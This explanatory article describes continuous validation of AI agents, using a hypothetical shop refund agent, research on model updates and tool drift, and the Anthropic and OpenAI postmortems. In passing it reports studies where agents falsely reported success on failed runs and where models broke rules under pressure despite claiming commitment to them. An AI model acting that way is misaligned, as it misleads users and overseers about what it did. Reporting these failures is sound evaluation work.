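# Continuous Validation of AI Agents: From Incidents to Diagnosis and Redesign

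## What is an agentic system, and what does it mean to validate one?

An AI agent, or agentic system, is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps, towards a goal. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process claims. Continuous validation means checking such a system throughout its working life, not only before release. Its developers monitor it in use, trace failures to their causes, change the design, test the change and keep monitoring. Most of the methods come from older branches of software engineering, but the research on agents is young. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) collected 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems for *Beyond Component Testing*, and 209 of them date from 2025 or 2026.

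### A refund agent and its parts

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent that handles refund requests. When a customer writes in a chat window, the agent reads the order, checks the shop's refund policy and pays the money back if the policy allows it. Under this policy, the shop refunds purchases within 30 days of delivery, never refunds sale items, and leaves anything above €100 to a human employee.

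The centre of the system is a foundation model, a general-purpose language model that the shop rents from an AI company. The model only produces text, and even a request to use a tool is text in a fixed format. The harness is everything that turns this text into action: the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before any customer's request), the tool connections, the memory handling, the permissions, and the control code that runs each requested tool and returns the result to the model. The shop's agent has three tools, `get_order`, `get_policy` and `issue_refund`. The tools rely on two data sources, an orders database and a policy text, which other departments of the shop maintain. The users are also part of the description, because their requests determine which of the agent's abilities matter.

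A failure can start in any of these parts or in how they interact. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore treats an evaluation of "an agent" as an evaluation of the model and harness together. An evaluation here is a set of tasks with a way of scoring the agent's performance on them.

The shop resembles a standard research set-up. *$\tau$-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) simulates a retailer with an orders database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy. A simulated user makes a request, and the score depends on the final state of the database and on what the agent told the user.

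### What a trace contains

A trace is the step-by-step record of one run. This one comes from the shop's agent on 20 May:

| Step | Origin | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer | Request for a refund on a desk lamp, order 4471 |
| 2 | Model | Call to `get_order` with the number 4471 |
| 3 | Tool | Desk lamp, €84, not a sale item, status "delivered", `date` 12 May |
| 4 | Model | Call to `get_policy` |
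| 5 | Tool | Text of the refund policy |
| 6 | Model | Calculation that 20 May is eight days after 12 May, so within the limit; call to `issue_refund` for €84 |
| 7 | Tool | "Success" and a payment number |
| 8 | Model | Message to the customer confirming the refund |

Mirto and colleagues describe each step of a trace by a state $s_t$, an action $a_t$ and a set of annotations $m_t$, such as timestamps and version tags. They want the annotations to be detailed enough to reconstruct why the step occurred. A trace is distinct from an outcome. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a flight-booking agent's last message may confirm a booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

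In the lamp's case, the outcome matches the message and every tool call succeeded, but the shop should not have paid. The lamp had reached the customer on 4 March, 77 days before the request. The `date` field held the delivery date until 10 May, when the team that runs the order system changed it to hold the date of the record's latest edit. The customer corrected a billing address on 12 May, so the field then held that date instead.

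### Verification, validation and benchmark scores

Verifying a system means checking whether it meets its specification. Suppose the shop's specification requires the agent to compare today's date with the order's `date` field and to refund if the gap is 30 days or less. The agent did exactly that, so it would pass verification.

Validating a system means checking whether it does what its users need under the conditions in which they use it. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, takes its definition from the quality standard ISO 9000: objective evidence that a system fulfils the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". The shop intended to refund recent purchases. The agent did not meet that intention, and checking it against the written rule could not have revealed the failure.

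The specification can also be wrong from the start, because some of what a business wants is never written down. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) had AI coding systems build customer-service agents from the material a real client might provide: handbooks, email threads, spreadsheets, call recordings and, in some tasks, a simulated client who revealed certain requirements only when asked. The best builder, Claude Opus 5, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the test conversations, compared with 82.2% for a reference written by experts. The builders could write and run their own tests before submitting their work, but they based those tests on their own reading of the records, so any misunderstanding went into both the agent and the tests. The experiment measured only AI builders, though Shi and colleagues note that human developers fail in similar ways.

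A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that an agent passes. It is evidence for validation only to the extent that the tasks resemble the intended use and the scoring correctly identifies success, and neither can safely be assumed. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran an agent that returned only empty responses on the airline tasks of $\tau$-bench. It passed 38% of them, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. In some of the tasks, the user requests something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the same state as one that correctly refuses.

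An average also hides how failures are distributed across tasks. Two refund agents could both score 80%, even if one fails only on gift cards, which make up a fifth of the tasks, and always fails on them, while the other fails one time in five on every task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separate such cases by running each task several times. If a share $p$ of a task's runs succeed, the task scores $(2p - 1)^2$, which is 1 when all runs end the same way and 0 when half of them fail. The agent's outcome consistency is the mean of these scores over all tasks. The first agent gets 1 because each task always passes or always fails, and the second gets $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$. The shop could deploy the first agent right away by sending gift card refunds to a person, but this wouldn't work for the second because it can fail on any task.

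Evaluations written for one agent come closer to validation. Anthropic's guide sketches one for a refund request. Code checks that the database shows a processed refund and a resolved ticket, that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the amount was at most 100, and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, assesses whether the agent explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the policy. This evaluation would still have passed the lamp refund unless its author had included an order whose record someone had edited after delivery.

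### Incidents, regressions and drift

An incident is an event during use in which the agent caused harm, failed at its task or behaved outside its limits. The lamp refund is one, but an incident need not cost money. Mirto and colleagues give the example of a support agent that follows different refund procedures for equivalent complaints.

A regression is a loss of performance or safety that appears after a change. The shop had one on 10 May, although nobody had changed the agent. Drift is gradual change in an agent's behaviour, inputs or surroundings without a deliberate release. If the shop's customers gradually started buying gifts for other people, and the agent handled the recipients' requests badly, its results would decline without any single change being the cause. The difference matters when engineers look for the cause, because a regression has a date and they can compare traces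 from before and after it.

### The loop in six steps

The feedback loop is the repeated path from an incident to a changed agent and back to observation. Authors divide it differently. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four phases: monitoring, anomaly detection, root cause localization and resolution. A six-phase division separates the design change from the test and release that follow it.

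| Step | Takes in | Hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Traces, complaints, business records | An incident with its trace |
| Diagnose | The incident, other traces, the history of changes | A cause, with evidence for it |
| Redesign | The cause | A changed version of the agent |
| Re-test | The changed version, a test made from the incident, all earlier tests | A decision to release or not, and a larger set of tests |
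| Release | The version that passed | A new version in use, with a way back to the old one |
| Monitor | Traces and records from the new version | Evidence that the failure has stopped, or signs of another |

**Detect.** On 22 May the shop's accountant compares a week of refunds with the courier's delivery records and finds 31 payments outside the 30-day limit. No technical alarm has gone off. Wang and colleagues describe failures that produce an error and failures that don't. In their refund example, one component outputs a field called `reason` where the payment service expects `refund_reason_code`, so the service rejects the request and an error appears in the log. Their expense agent's failure is harder to detect. The agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and pays for it, and every step in the trace completes normally. The lamp refund also produces no error.

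An experiment by the same group illustrates the harm that delay can cause. They ran 32 small tasks three times each, with a planted mistake in 72 of the 96 runs. With no intervention, 25% of runs ended in the correct state and 50% avoided unsafe operations. Repair after the end of a run raised the share ending in the correct state to 99%, but the share without unsafe operations stayed at 50%, because the agent could correct an order but could not undo what it had already done to the wrong one. When a detector interrupted runs partway, the share without unsafe operations rose to 87.5%. We can infer little from these rates about how often real agents fail, because the faults were planted, but the same limit on late repair applies to the shop, where a new version of the agent cannot recover the 31 payments that have already left the account.

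**Diagnose.** The engineers open the trace of order 4471. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) defines the root cause as the first divergence from a correct execution. The harm occurred at step 7, when the payment went through, but the run first diverged at step 3, when the wrong date came in. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that errors often originate early and surface later, and that different faults can show similar symptoms. A miscounted number of days or an outdated policy would have produced the same payment, but here the count is right and the policy is current. The `date` field matches the courier's record in a trace from early May but not in the trace from 20 May, and the order team's change log shows the day in between when the field changed.

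**Redesign.** The easiest repair is to add a warning about the field to the system prompt. The engineers prefer to make `get_order` return a separate, clearly named delivery date, and to have the code behind `issue_refund` check the 30-day limit, so that the check applies whatever text the model produces.

**Re-test.** The engineers turn the lamp order into a test case in which the delivery is 77 days old, the record was recently edited, and the correct outcome is no refund. Anthropic's guide recommends turning the failures that users report into test cases, and testing both where a behaviour should occur and where it should not. So the engineers add a matching case in which the lamp arrived eight days ago and the agent must refund it. Without this second case, an agent that refused every refund would pass. The engineers add both cases to the regression suite, the tests that the team runs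 again after each change. The team runs every test several times because the model's output varies from run to run.

**Release.** In a staged release, the shop first uses the new version for 5% of conversations, then increases the share as long as the measurements stay acceptable. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process for Claude's research feature. Because an update could interrupt agents midway through long tasks, Anthropic ran the old and new versions side by side and shifted traffic gradually. A refund conversation would have the same problem if it changed versions between the policy check and the payment.

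**Monitor.** The team automates the accountant's comparison to run daily and also counts refusals, in case the new rule is too strict. Late refunds fall to zero. But refusals rise among customers who collected their parcels in the shop, because those orders have no delivery date, so the team starts the loop again.

### Where the idea comes from

The practice of rerunning old tests after every change comes from regression testing. According to Mirto and colleagues, this method treats earlier behaviour as a stable baseline, but an agent's baseline can go out of date when its model is updated or its surroundings change. Evidence from earlier tests therefore becomes less reliable unless someone refreshes it. Of the 262 papers they examined, only 14 deal mainly with how long such evidence stays valid, while 105 deal mainly with behaviour.

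The rule that a failed test blocks the release comes from continuous delivery, the practice of keeping software ready for release by testing every change automatically. Anthropic advises teams that use its coding agent to collect 20 to 50 real tasks, run them on a schedule and after any change to the agent's configuration, and use the results to decide whether to accept the change.

The diagnostic step draws most on site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. Engineers in this field write postmortems, which record an incident's impact, its causes and the actions that should prevent a repeat. Google's *Postmortem Culture* traces the "blameless" form to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill. The writer of a blameless postmortem assumes that everyone acted well on the information they had, and asks why that information was incomplete. This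 approach suits the lamp refund, where stopping at "the model made a mistake" would have been easy but wrong. Google credits the practice with fewer outages but gives no figures.

The practice of monitoring for drift after deployment came from operators of older machine-learning models, such as fraud detectors. In 2023 NIST wrote that ongoing testing or monitoring was a common way to assess the validity of deployed AI systems.

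Researchers applied these habits to agents in stages. *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) started from test-driven development, in which programmers write the test before the code, and extended it past release, with results from use feeding back into the design. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) also described evaluation as an ongoing process, but called the idea still emerging. In March 2026, *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026), an IBM paper on tools for finding and repairing faults in agents, called for validation as "a continuous engineering process rather than an evaluation afterthought", with feedback loops that connect incident detection, diagnosis and design refinement. The IBM group offered this as a lesson from work on the company's own agent, and had not compared teams that run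 such a loop with teams that do not.

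## Why is an evaluation before release not enough?

An evaluation before release tests an agent with one model, one set of tools, one body of data and one guess about its users. The shop's refund agent could have scored well on 9 May and still have started overpaying the next day, when another team changed the meaning of the `date` field, even though nobody had changed the agent's code. The foundation model, its servers, the documents and data, the business rules and the users' requests can also change, and the people who change them may not know that the agent exists.

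### The foundation model

The most drastic change is retirement, when an AI company switches a model off. Every request to the model then fails, and the developers who built on it have to move to another. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and estimated that 82% of them came after the shutdown date. Human annotators classed 40% of these late changes as repairs and 45% as planned work with no mention of breakage. Some applications had failed silently. In one dog-breed identifier, the error-handling code replaced the missing model's reply with a fixed answer, so the application always returned "Golden Retriever".

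A replacement model that works can still behave differently from the old one. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), a newer model may follow some instructions more strictly or interpret an ambiguous phrase differently, so the same system prompt produces different behavior. These differences can also break the harness. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) tested seven Claude models on 25 programming prompts. Results were stable across models for login and database functions but varied for tasks with a strict output format. For instance, Opus 4.5 wrapped the requested output in an extra object, which would stop a program that expects the bare format.

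An average score can hide such losses. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, study negative flips, which are items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the negative flip rate is

$$\text{NFR} = \Pr[c_{\text{new}} = 0 \mid c_{\text{old}} = 1].$$

Suppose the refund agent passes 80 of 100 test conversations with its old model and 85 with the new one. It may have gained 15 and lost 10 of the original 80, a rate of 12.5%. Customers with requests like those ten would then get worse service, even though the overall score rose. Sheng and Lu found such flips in every update they tested on short programming tasks. On one benchmark, the old models had solved between 121 and 296 tasks, depending on the pair, and the new models failed between 17 and 40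 of those. These were small open models without a reasoning phase, so the rates may not carry over to the models that most companies rent.

The number of item-level losses can also depend on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured these losses in six model families that judged search results, and in nearly every family, one of its two prompts led to far more losses than the other. A model provider can't test for this because it doesn't have the shop's prompt.

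Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested the effect of changing only an agent's model. They gave three open models the same role description, remembered decisions and rules from 12 regulated fields, then pressed each to break a rule. Gemma complied in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Two of the three possible swaps changed compliance by more than rerunning the same model did, by 3.3 and 2.5 points. Both shifts are small, and the smaller was barely statistically significant. In every run, each model had first declared a strong commitment to the rules, so an operator could not have detected these differences by asking the new model whether it would follow them.

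The model can also change while its name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) report in *Silent Updates* that DeepSeek has served several successive models under the name `deepseek-chat` since May 2024. Of the nine providers they examined, only two published a central list showing which dated version each such name currently refers to. None gave outsiders a way to match a response to the safety evaluation of the model that produced it.

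Two cases from 2026 suggest that a model can change after release without users being told. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) queried Claude Sonnet 5 every day. On six days in September, the model reported a different knowledge cutoff and wrote comments about 16% longer. The old cutoff and the old length both returned for one day in the middle of this period. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same test on a dated GPT-4o version in May and June, and found a large effect in May but exactly zero in all eight June repetitions. The paper attributes the difference to a silent model update, but eight exact zeros could also come from a fault in the test software.

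Even a developer who pins a dated version can't keep it for long. Kim cites trackers that put a model's life at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. Anthropic had retired every Claude 3 model by April 2026 and retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in June, with roughly two to four months' notice. OpenAI scheduled six models, including GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1, to shut down on 23 October 2026. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes forced moves to a new model roughly every 12 months, each affecting every product built on the old one. An evaluation from January may therefore describe a model that nobody can run by December.

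### The servers that run the model

A provider can change the inference engine, the software that runs a model, without changing the model's weights. Engines differ in their default settings and in how they order and round their arithmetic. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from a ranking of candidates. If two candidates are ranked almost equally, a rounding difference can swap their order, and the rest of the text then follows from a different token.

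*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment by Pape and colleagues, who changed only the inference engine and kept the weights, prompts, precision and hardware fixed. One model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems varied by 16.6 percentage points across five engines. The size of the effect depends heavily on the model, so developers can't apply a standard correction. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared four engines and found a gap between the best and the worst of 4.55 points for a distilled DeepSeek model and 0.22 for Llama 3.1.

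Outside observers can't easily tell a server change from chance. Chishti and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write a database function. Its code passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspected an infrastructure change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary variation could also explain the result. The next section describes regressions in Claude and in OpenAI's coding agent Codex for which there is better evidence.

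### Tools and their descriptions

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which servers give the model each tool's name, description and arguments. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 MCP servers through 9,273 versions. By the latest version, developers had changed 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

To measure the effect on agents, the group had a language model rewrite 123 servers in the ways real developers do, telling it to keep the old functions working. The group then ran the same 201 tasks on the original and rewritten servers. After five rounds of changes, an LLM judge's score for completed work fell from 7.23 to 6.24 out of 10 for GPT-5.4 and from 7.22 to 6.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 7.15 to 6.77 for Claude Opus 4.6. A one-off evaluation on the original servers would have given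 the three models nearly equal scores.

This can happen even when nothing breaks. In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai, and the ticket tool accepted either a city's name or a station code. A later rewrite of the tool's description mentioned that another tool could look up the codes. Although its original call would still have worked, the agent now looked up the codes first and searched only between two particular stations, so it missed the other trains.

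Liu and colleagues also tried 50 older versions of real servers, on which GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower than on the current ones. This confirms that results depend on the version, but not that updates make agents worse, since GPT-5.4 did better on the newer versions.

Agents that remember earlier work can also keep using a tool the old way after it changes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) let agents complete a task, silently changed one detail of the tool, and then set a similar task. In one case, a calendar service renamed the field `attendees` to `guests`. The agent could see the new name in the tool's definition but wrote `attendees` again. The service accepted the call, ignored the unknown field and stored a meeting with no participants, and the agent told the user that the meeting was scheduled.

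In other changes, as in the lamp refund, a number kept its format but changed its meaning. Priority 1, for example, went from highest to lowest. When the documentation gave only the permitted range, agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, agents with up-to-date experience in 100%, and agents with outdated experience in 23%. When full documentation was available, experienced agents rarely looked at it, so they still failed on more than half of the tasks, and they reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs. Making the agent check the stored result after each write helped, but it more than doubled the number of model calls.

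A tool call can stay valid in form while its effect changes. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes cases in which new code behind a tool changes who can see a result or where it goes. Tests that look for rejected calls will miss these changes, and the agent cannot be relied on to report them either. According to *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), an experiment by Kraishan found that agents flag plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

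### Data, rules and requests

Evidence on the remaining kinds of change is thinner. Agents often search documents using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If the documents change but the index of embeddings isn't updated, the search returns outdated passages, and nothing in the agent's fluent answer shows that they are outdated. The practitioners in InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) listed embedding drift among the problems they meet when running agents.

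In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) took memories that agents had written for themselves and moved them from one model to another. Records with fixed fields transferred reliably. With compressed notes in ordinary language, accuracy rose or fell by 9 to 13 points, depending on the direction of the move. Goyal and Ray advise developers to treat a model upgrade as a memory migration too.

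Businesses change their rules, often at short notice. If the shop extends its refund period to 60 days for Christmas, `get_policy` will return the correct policy text immediately, but an agent with a note in its memory that "refunds end after 30 days" may not check it. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Nakayashiki (2026), who gave agents inherited memories containing an outdated rule. The agents rarely consulted the source record when they had a budget of two checks, but consulted it in 88.7% of cases when they had four.

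Changes in what users ask can lower an agent's success rate even if it handles each kind of request as well as before. If a share $w_k$ of requests are of kind $k$ and the agent succeeds on a share $s_k$ of them, its overall success rate is $\sum_k w_k s_k$. Suppose the refund agent succeeds on 95% of ordinary requests and 40% of those about gifts. Its overall success rate is 89.5% when 10% of requests are about gifts, but falls to 73% when 40% are.

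Memory can make a new kind of request even harder to handle. Xu and colleagues cite work by Dabas and colleagues (2026) in which stored preferences altered tool calls in situations where those preferences didn't apply. But researchers have seldom followed real users over time. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues collected, 175 used simulated environments and 54 used real ones. In 190 of the 262, no human was involved in the agent's operation.

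### Five mismatches with classical testing

Mirto and colleagues trace the difficulty to five assumptions of classical software testing that agents do not meet. The last column applies each assumption to the refund agent.

| Mismatch | Classical assumption | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | The same test gives the same or an equivalent result each time | The same request can lead to different tool calls, so testers must decide how much variation to accept |
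| Decomposition | Tests of the parts, with a limited set of tests of their interaction, support claims about the whole | `get_order` returns what is in the database and the model counts the days correctly, but the refund is wrong |
| Specification | Developers can state requirements as exact inputs and outputs | "Pass difficult cases to an employee" depends on the situation |
| Environment | Stable test data and stand-ins can represent working conditions | Live databases, outside services and customers keep changing |
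| Temporal | Testers establish correctness before release | Memory, updates and new routines make earlier evidence out of date |

Mirto and colleagues synthesized this list themselves rather than counting failures in the papers, and they grant that parts of it are old. Testers of distributed software have long dealt with programs that behave differently from run to run, and engineers of software-controlled machines are used to changing surroundings. The group sees three properties as specific to agents, or much worse in them: the possible actions are too open-ended to list, ordinary-language descriptions that anyone can silently change serve as contracts between parts, and memory makes behaviour depend on history. Classical tests remain useful wherever a part has stable inputs and outputs. For example, they can show that the code behind `issue_refund` enforces the 30-day limit, but not that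 the agent as a whole treats customers correctly.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Small changes matter more as tasks get longer. If every step of a task succeeds with probability $p$, and the run fails as soon as one step fails, a run of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, use four steps at 90%, which gives $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. For 100 steps:

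$$0.995^{100} \approx 0.61, \qquad 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

If a change lowers the success rate of each step from 99.5% to 99%, the share of 100-step runs that succeed drops from about 61% to about 37%. A test of single steps would hardly reveal this, because in 200 tool calls a tester would expect one failure before the change and two after it. To complete 90% of 100-step runs, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.9% per step.

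The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never recovers, and neither holds for real agents. Errors tend to cluster. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), the agent wasted 27% of steps that followed a useful one, but 80% of those that followed six or more wasted steps in a row. Clustering concentrates the failures in fewer runs and leaves those runs in a worse state. If 1% of steps fail but the failures come in bursts of five, a burst starts at 0.2% of steps, so about 82% of 100-step runs contain no failures.

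Recovery weakens the result further, because an agent that notices and repairs a share $r$ of its failed steps has a success rate per step of $1 - (1 - p)(1 - r)$. At $p = 0.99$, repairing half of the failed steps raises the run's success rate to 61%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to about 90%.

But an agent can only repair errors it notices. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Zhu and others in which failures without an error message lowered recovery by 37%. Suppose an agent repairs 80% of explicit errors and therefore completes about 82% of its 100-step runs. If its errors became silent and recovery fell by that proportion, to about 50%, it would complete only about 61%. A tool update that replaces error messages with silent acceptance could therefore sharply lower the completion rate on long tasks, even if no single step fails more often.

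### One-off evaluation and continuing validation compared

| | One-off evaluation | Continuing validation |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the test | One version of the agent, with the model, tools and data of that day | The agent in use, with everything it depends on, and each new version |
| Time | Once, before release | Before release, after every known change, and at intervals in between |
| Evidence | Scores on a fixed set of tasks | The same scores, plus traces, complaints, business records and tests made from incidents |
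| After a failure | Developers delay or cancel the release | Developers limit the agent or restore an earlier version, find the cause, change the design and add a test |

A one-off evaluation allows a fair comparison because every system gets the same tasks under the same conditions. Monitoring live use cannot do this, since one shop's customers may bring harder cases than another's. Liu and colleagues could show that Opus 4.6 tolerates tool changes better than its rivals only because they tested all the models on the same altered servers.

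An evaluation before release can also stop a dangerous agent before it harms anyone. Monitoring detects a failure only after a user has encountered it, and the shop never recovered its 31 late refunds. If an agent can delete records or move large sums, even one such failure may do unacceptable damage. Chishti and colleagues propose a pre-release gate that blocks a new model if, for example, it fails a single security test. They admit they set their own thresholds by intuition.

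Developers who validate continuously keep the evaluation before release and repeat it after each change. This seems uncommon, at least in the open-source projects that Kim studied, where only 4.5% of the messages attached to model changes mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite, though some developers may have tested without writing it down. The practice is difficult partly because companies don't record a supplier's new model as a change of their own, so ordinary change control misses it. *Recursive Governance* (2026) therefore proposes suspending an agent as soon as its model changes and reinstating it only after a new validation. This rule is severe for a service that customers use every day, and some laws and industry rules set narrower triggers, which a later section covers.

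For the repeated test, *RADE* (2026) recommends two sets of tasks: a lasting regression set, which shows whether old abilities survive, and a fresh set that reflects how conditions have shifted. It also gives a simple measure of how much an update changes. If $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$, such as paying, refusing or passing the case to an employee, then

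$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of requests the team tests on. If 12 of 200 test requests get a different type of outcome after an update, $D$ is 6%, and the team knows which 12 conversations to read. Some of them may be improvements. The measure has a blind spot, though: if the new version refunds €48 where the old one refunded €84, both count as "pay", so the team still has to check the amounts.

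## What happened when AI companies' own coding agents got worse?

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents. A programmer describes a task, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until the task is done. The refund shop rents its model and can't see how the supplier runs it, but Anthropic and OpenAI control every layer of their agents, including the model, the servers and the system prompt. Even so, customers of both companies complained for weeks that the agents had got worse before engineers could explain why. The companies published three accounts of what they found.

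### Anthropic, August to September 2025

In early August 2025, some users reported that Claude's answers had gotten worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company at first couldn't distinguish these reports from normal variation in user feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three bugs in the software that serves its models.

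| Fault | Introduced | Repaired | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Fix on 4 September, complete on Anthropic's own platforms and Google Cloud by 16 September | 30 days to the fix, 42 to the end of that rollout |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | 2 September | 8 days |
| Compiler bug in the choice of tokens | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | 9 or 10 days, and 17 or 18 days |

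From 5 August, the first bug misrouted about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a context window of a million tokens, and the answers got worse. (The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once.) On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to the load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

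Even a low misrouting rate per request can affect many users. At 0.8%, a user who sends 45 separately routed messages has a $1 - 0.992^{45} \approx 30\%$ chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. Over the whole period, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a conversation sent to a wrong server tended to stay there. Some users therefore got many bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

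The second bug was a misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and obvious syntax errors in code. Engineers undid the change and added a test for unexpected characters to the deployment process.

The third bug went back to at least December 2024, when engineers noticed that Claude on TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable next token at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose that token. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to rounding. The models compute probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chip, may run some operations at 32 bits for speed. In a simplified example, the most probable token has a probability of 0.4010, which becomes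 about 0.4004 at 16 bits. If one operation finds the maximum at 32 bits and the next keeps only tokens whose 16-bit value reaches that maximum, the most probable token is dropped because 0.4004 is less than 0.4010.

In late August 2025, the engineers deployed a rewrite that removed this mismatch. They also deleted the December workaround because they believed the rewrite had fixed the underlying problem. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in approximate top-k, an operation the servers used to find the most probable tokens quickly. It should make mistakes only among improbable tokens, but for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), it sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after approximate top-k, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the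 same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic confirmed this bug only for Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, it relied on user reports that fit the pattern. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution. The engineers then switched to the exact version of the operation after finding that its speed penalty was much smaller than before.

Anthropic's engineers had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and given changes to a small "canary" group first. Anthropic says the evaluations missed the bugs because they were noisy and because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a task can still succeed when one step goes wrong. The first bug would also have been hard to see in an average score. If 0.8% of single-request tests had reached the wrong servers and all of those had failed, the score would have dropped by only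 0.8 points. Anthropic promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch such errors, which suggests that the earlier evaluations mostly had not taken the same route as customers' requests.

Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic restricts when engineers may read users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so complaints on social media came without the traces engineers needed to reproduce the fault. The company also lacked a way to connect complaints with its recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately suspected the load-balancing change made that day.

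Within six days of that jump, engineers had fixed the routing, stopped the corrupted output and removed the compiler bug from Haiku 3.5. The routing bug lasted 30 days, but for most of that time, before the jump, it affected few requests. Besides the production tests, Anthropic promised evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy.

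### OpenAI, October 2025

Complaints about Codex increased around 15 September 2025, when OpenAI launched the model GPT-5-Codex. Tibo reported for the Codex team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) that neither OpenAI's own use of the agent nor its main product metrics confirmed the complaints. The team still decided it didn't understand the problem well enough, and in late October it assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full-time. They published their findings on 31 October.

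OpenAI began by collecting better evidence. The day after announcing the investigation, it released a new version of Codex's `/feedback` command that let users mark a result as good, bad or a bug and describe it in their own words. Engineers could then trace a reported conversation through OpenAI's systems to the hardware that ran the model. With this tool and others built for the purpose, the team triaged more than 100 reports a day. A separate squad spent the week proposing possible causes, then rejecting them or fixing what it found.

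The team also reduced the number of things that could be wrong. It moved all employees to the same setup as customers and removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a piece of code on for some requests and off for others. It was removing 80 more at the time of publication. Sixty independent on/off flags allow $2^{60}$ combinations, or about $10^{18}$, which is too many for any test suite to cover.

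| Suspect | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Evaluations on every type, plus a statistical model of user retention | Slightly worse performance on some older hardware, which the team removed |
| Compaction (summarising long sessions) | Evaluations with repeated compaction | Performance fell as the number of compactions rose |
| Constrained sampling | Inspection of answers that switched language | A bug in fewer than 0.25% of sessions |
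| Encoding of requests | Review of over 100 code changes, comparison of raw tokens across months | Two extra newline characters, with no effect on performance |
| Codex versions since 0.40 | Evaluations of each version | No loss, and about 10% fewer tokens from version 0.45 |
| Web search and two months of prompt changes | Evaluations with and without them | No regression |

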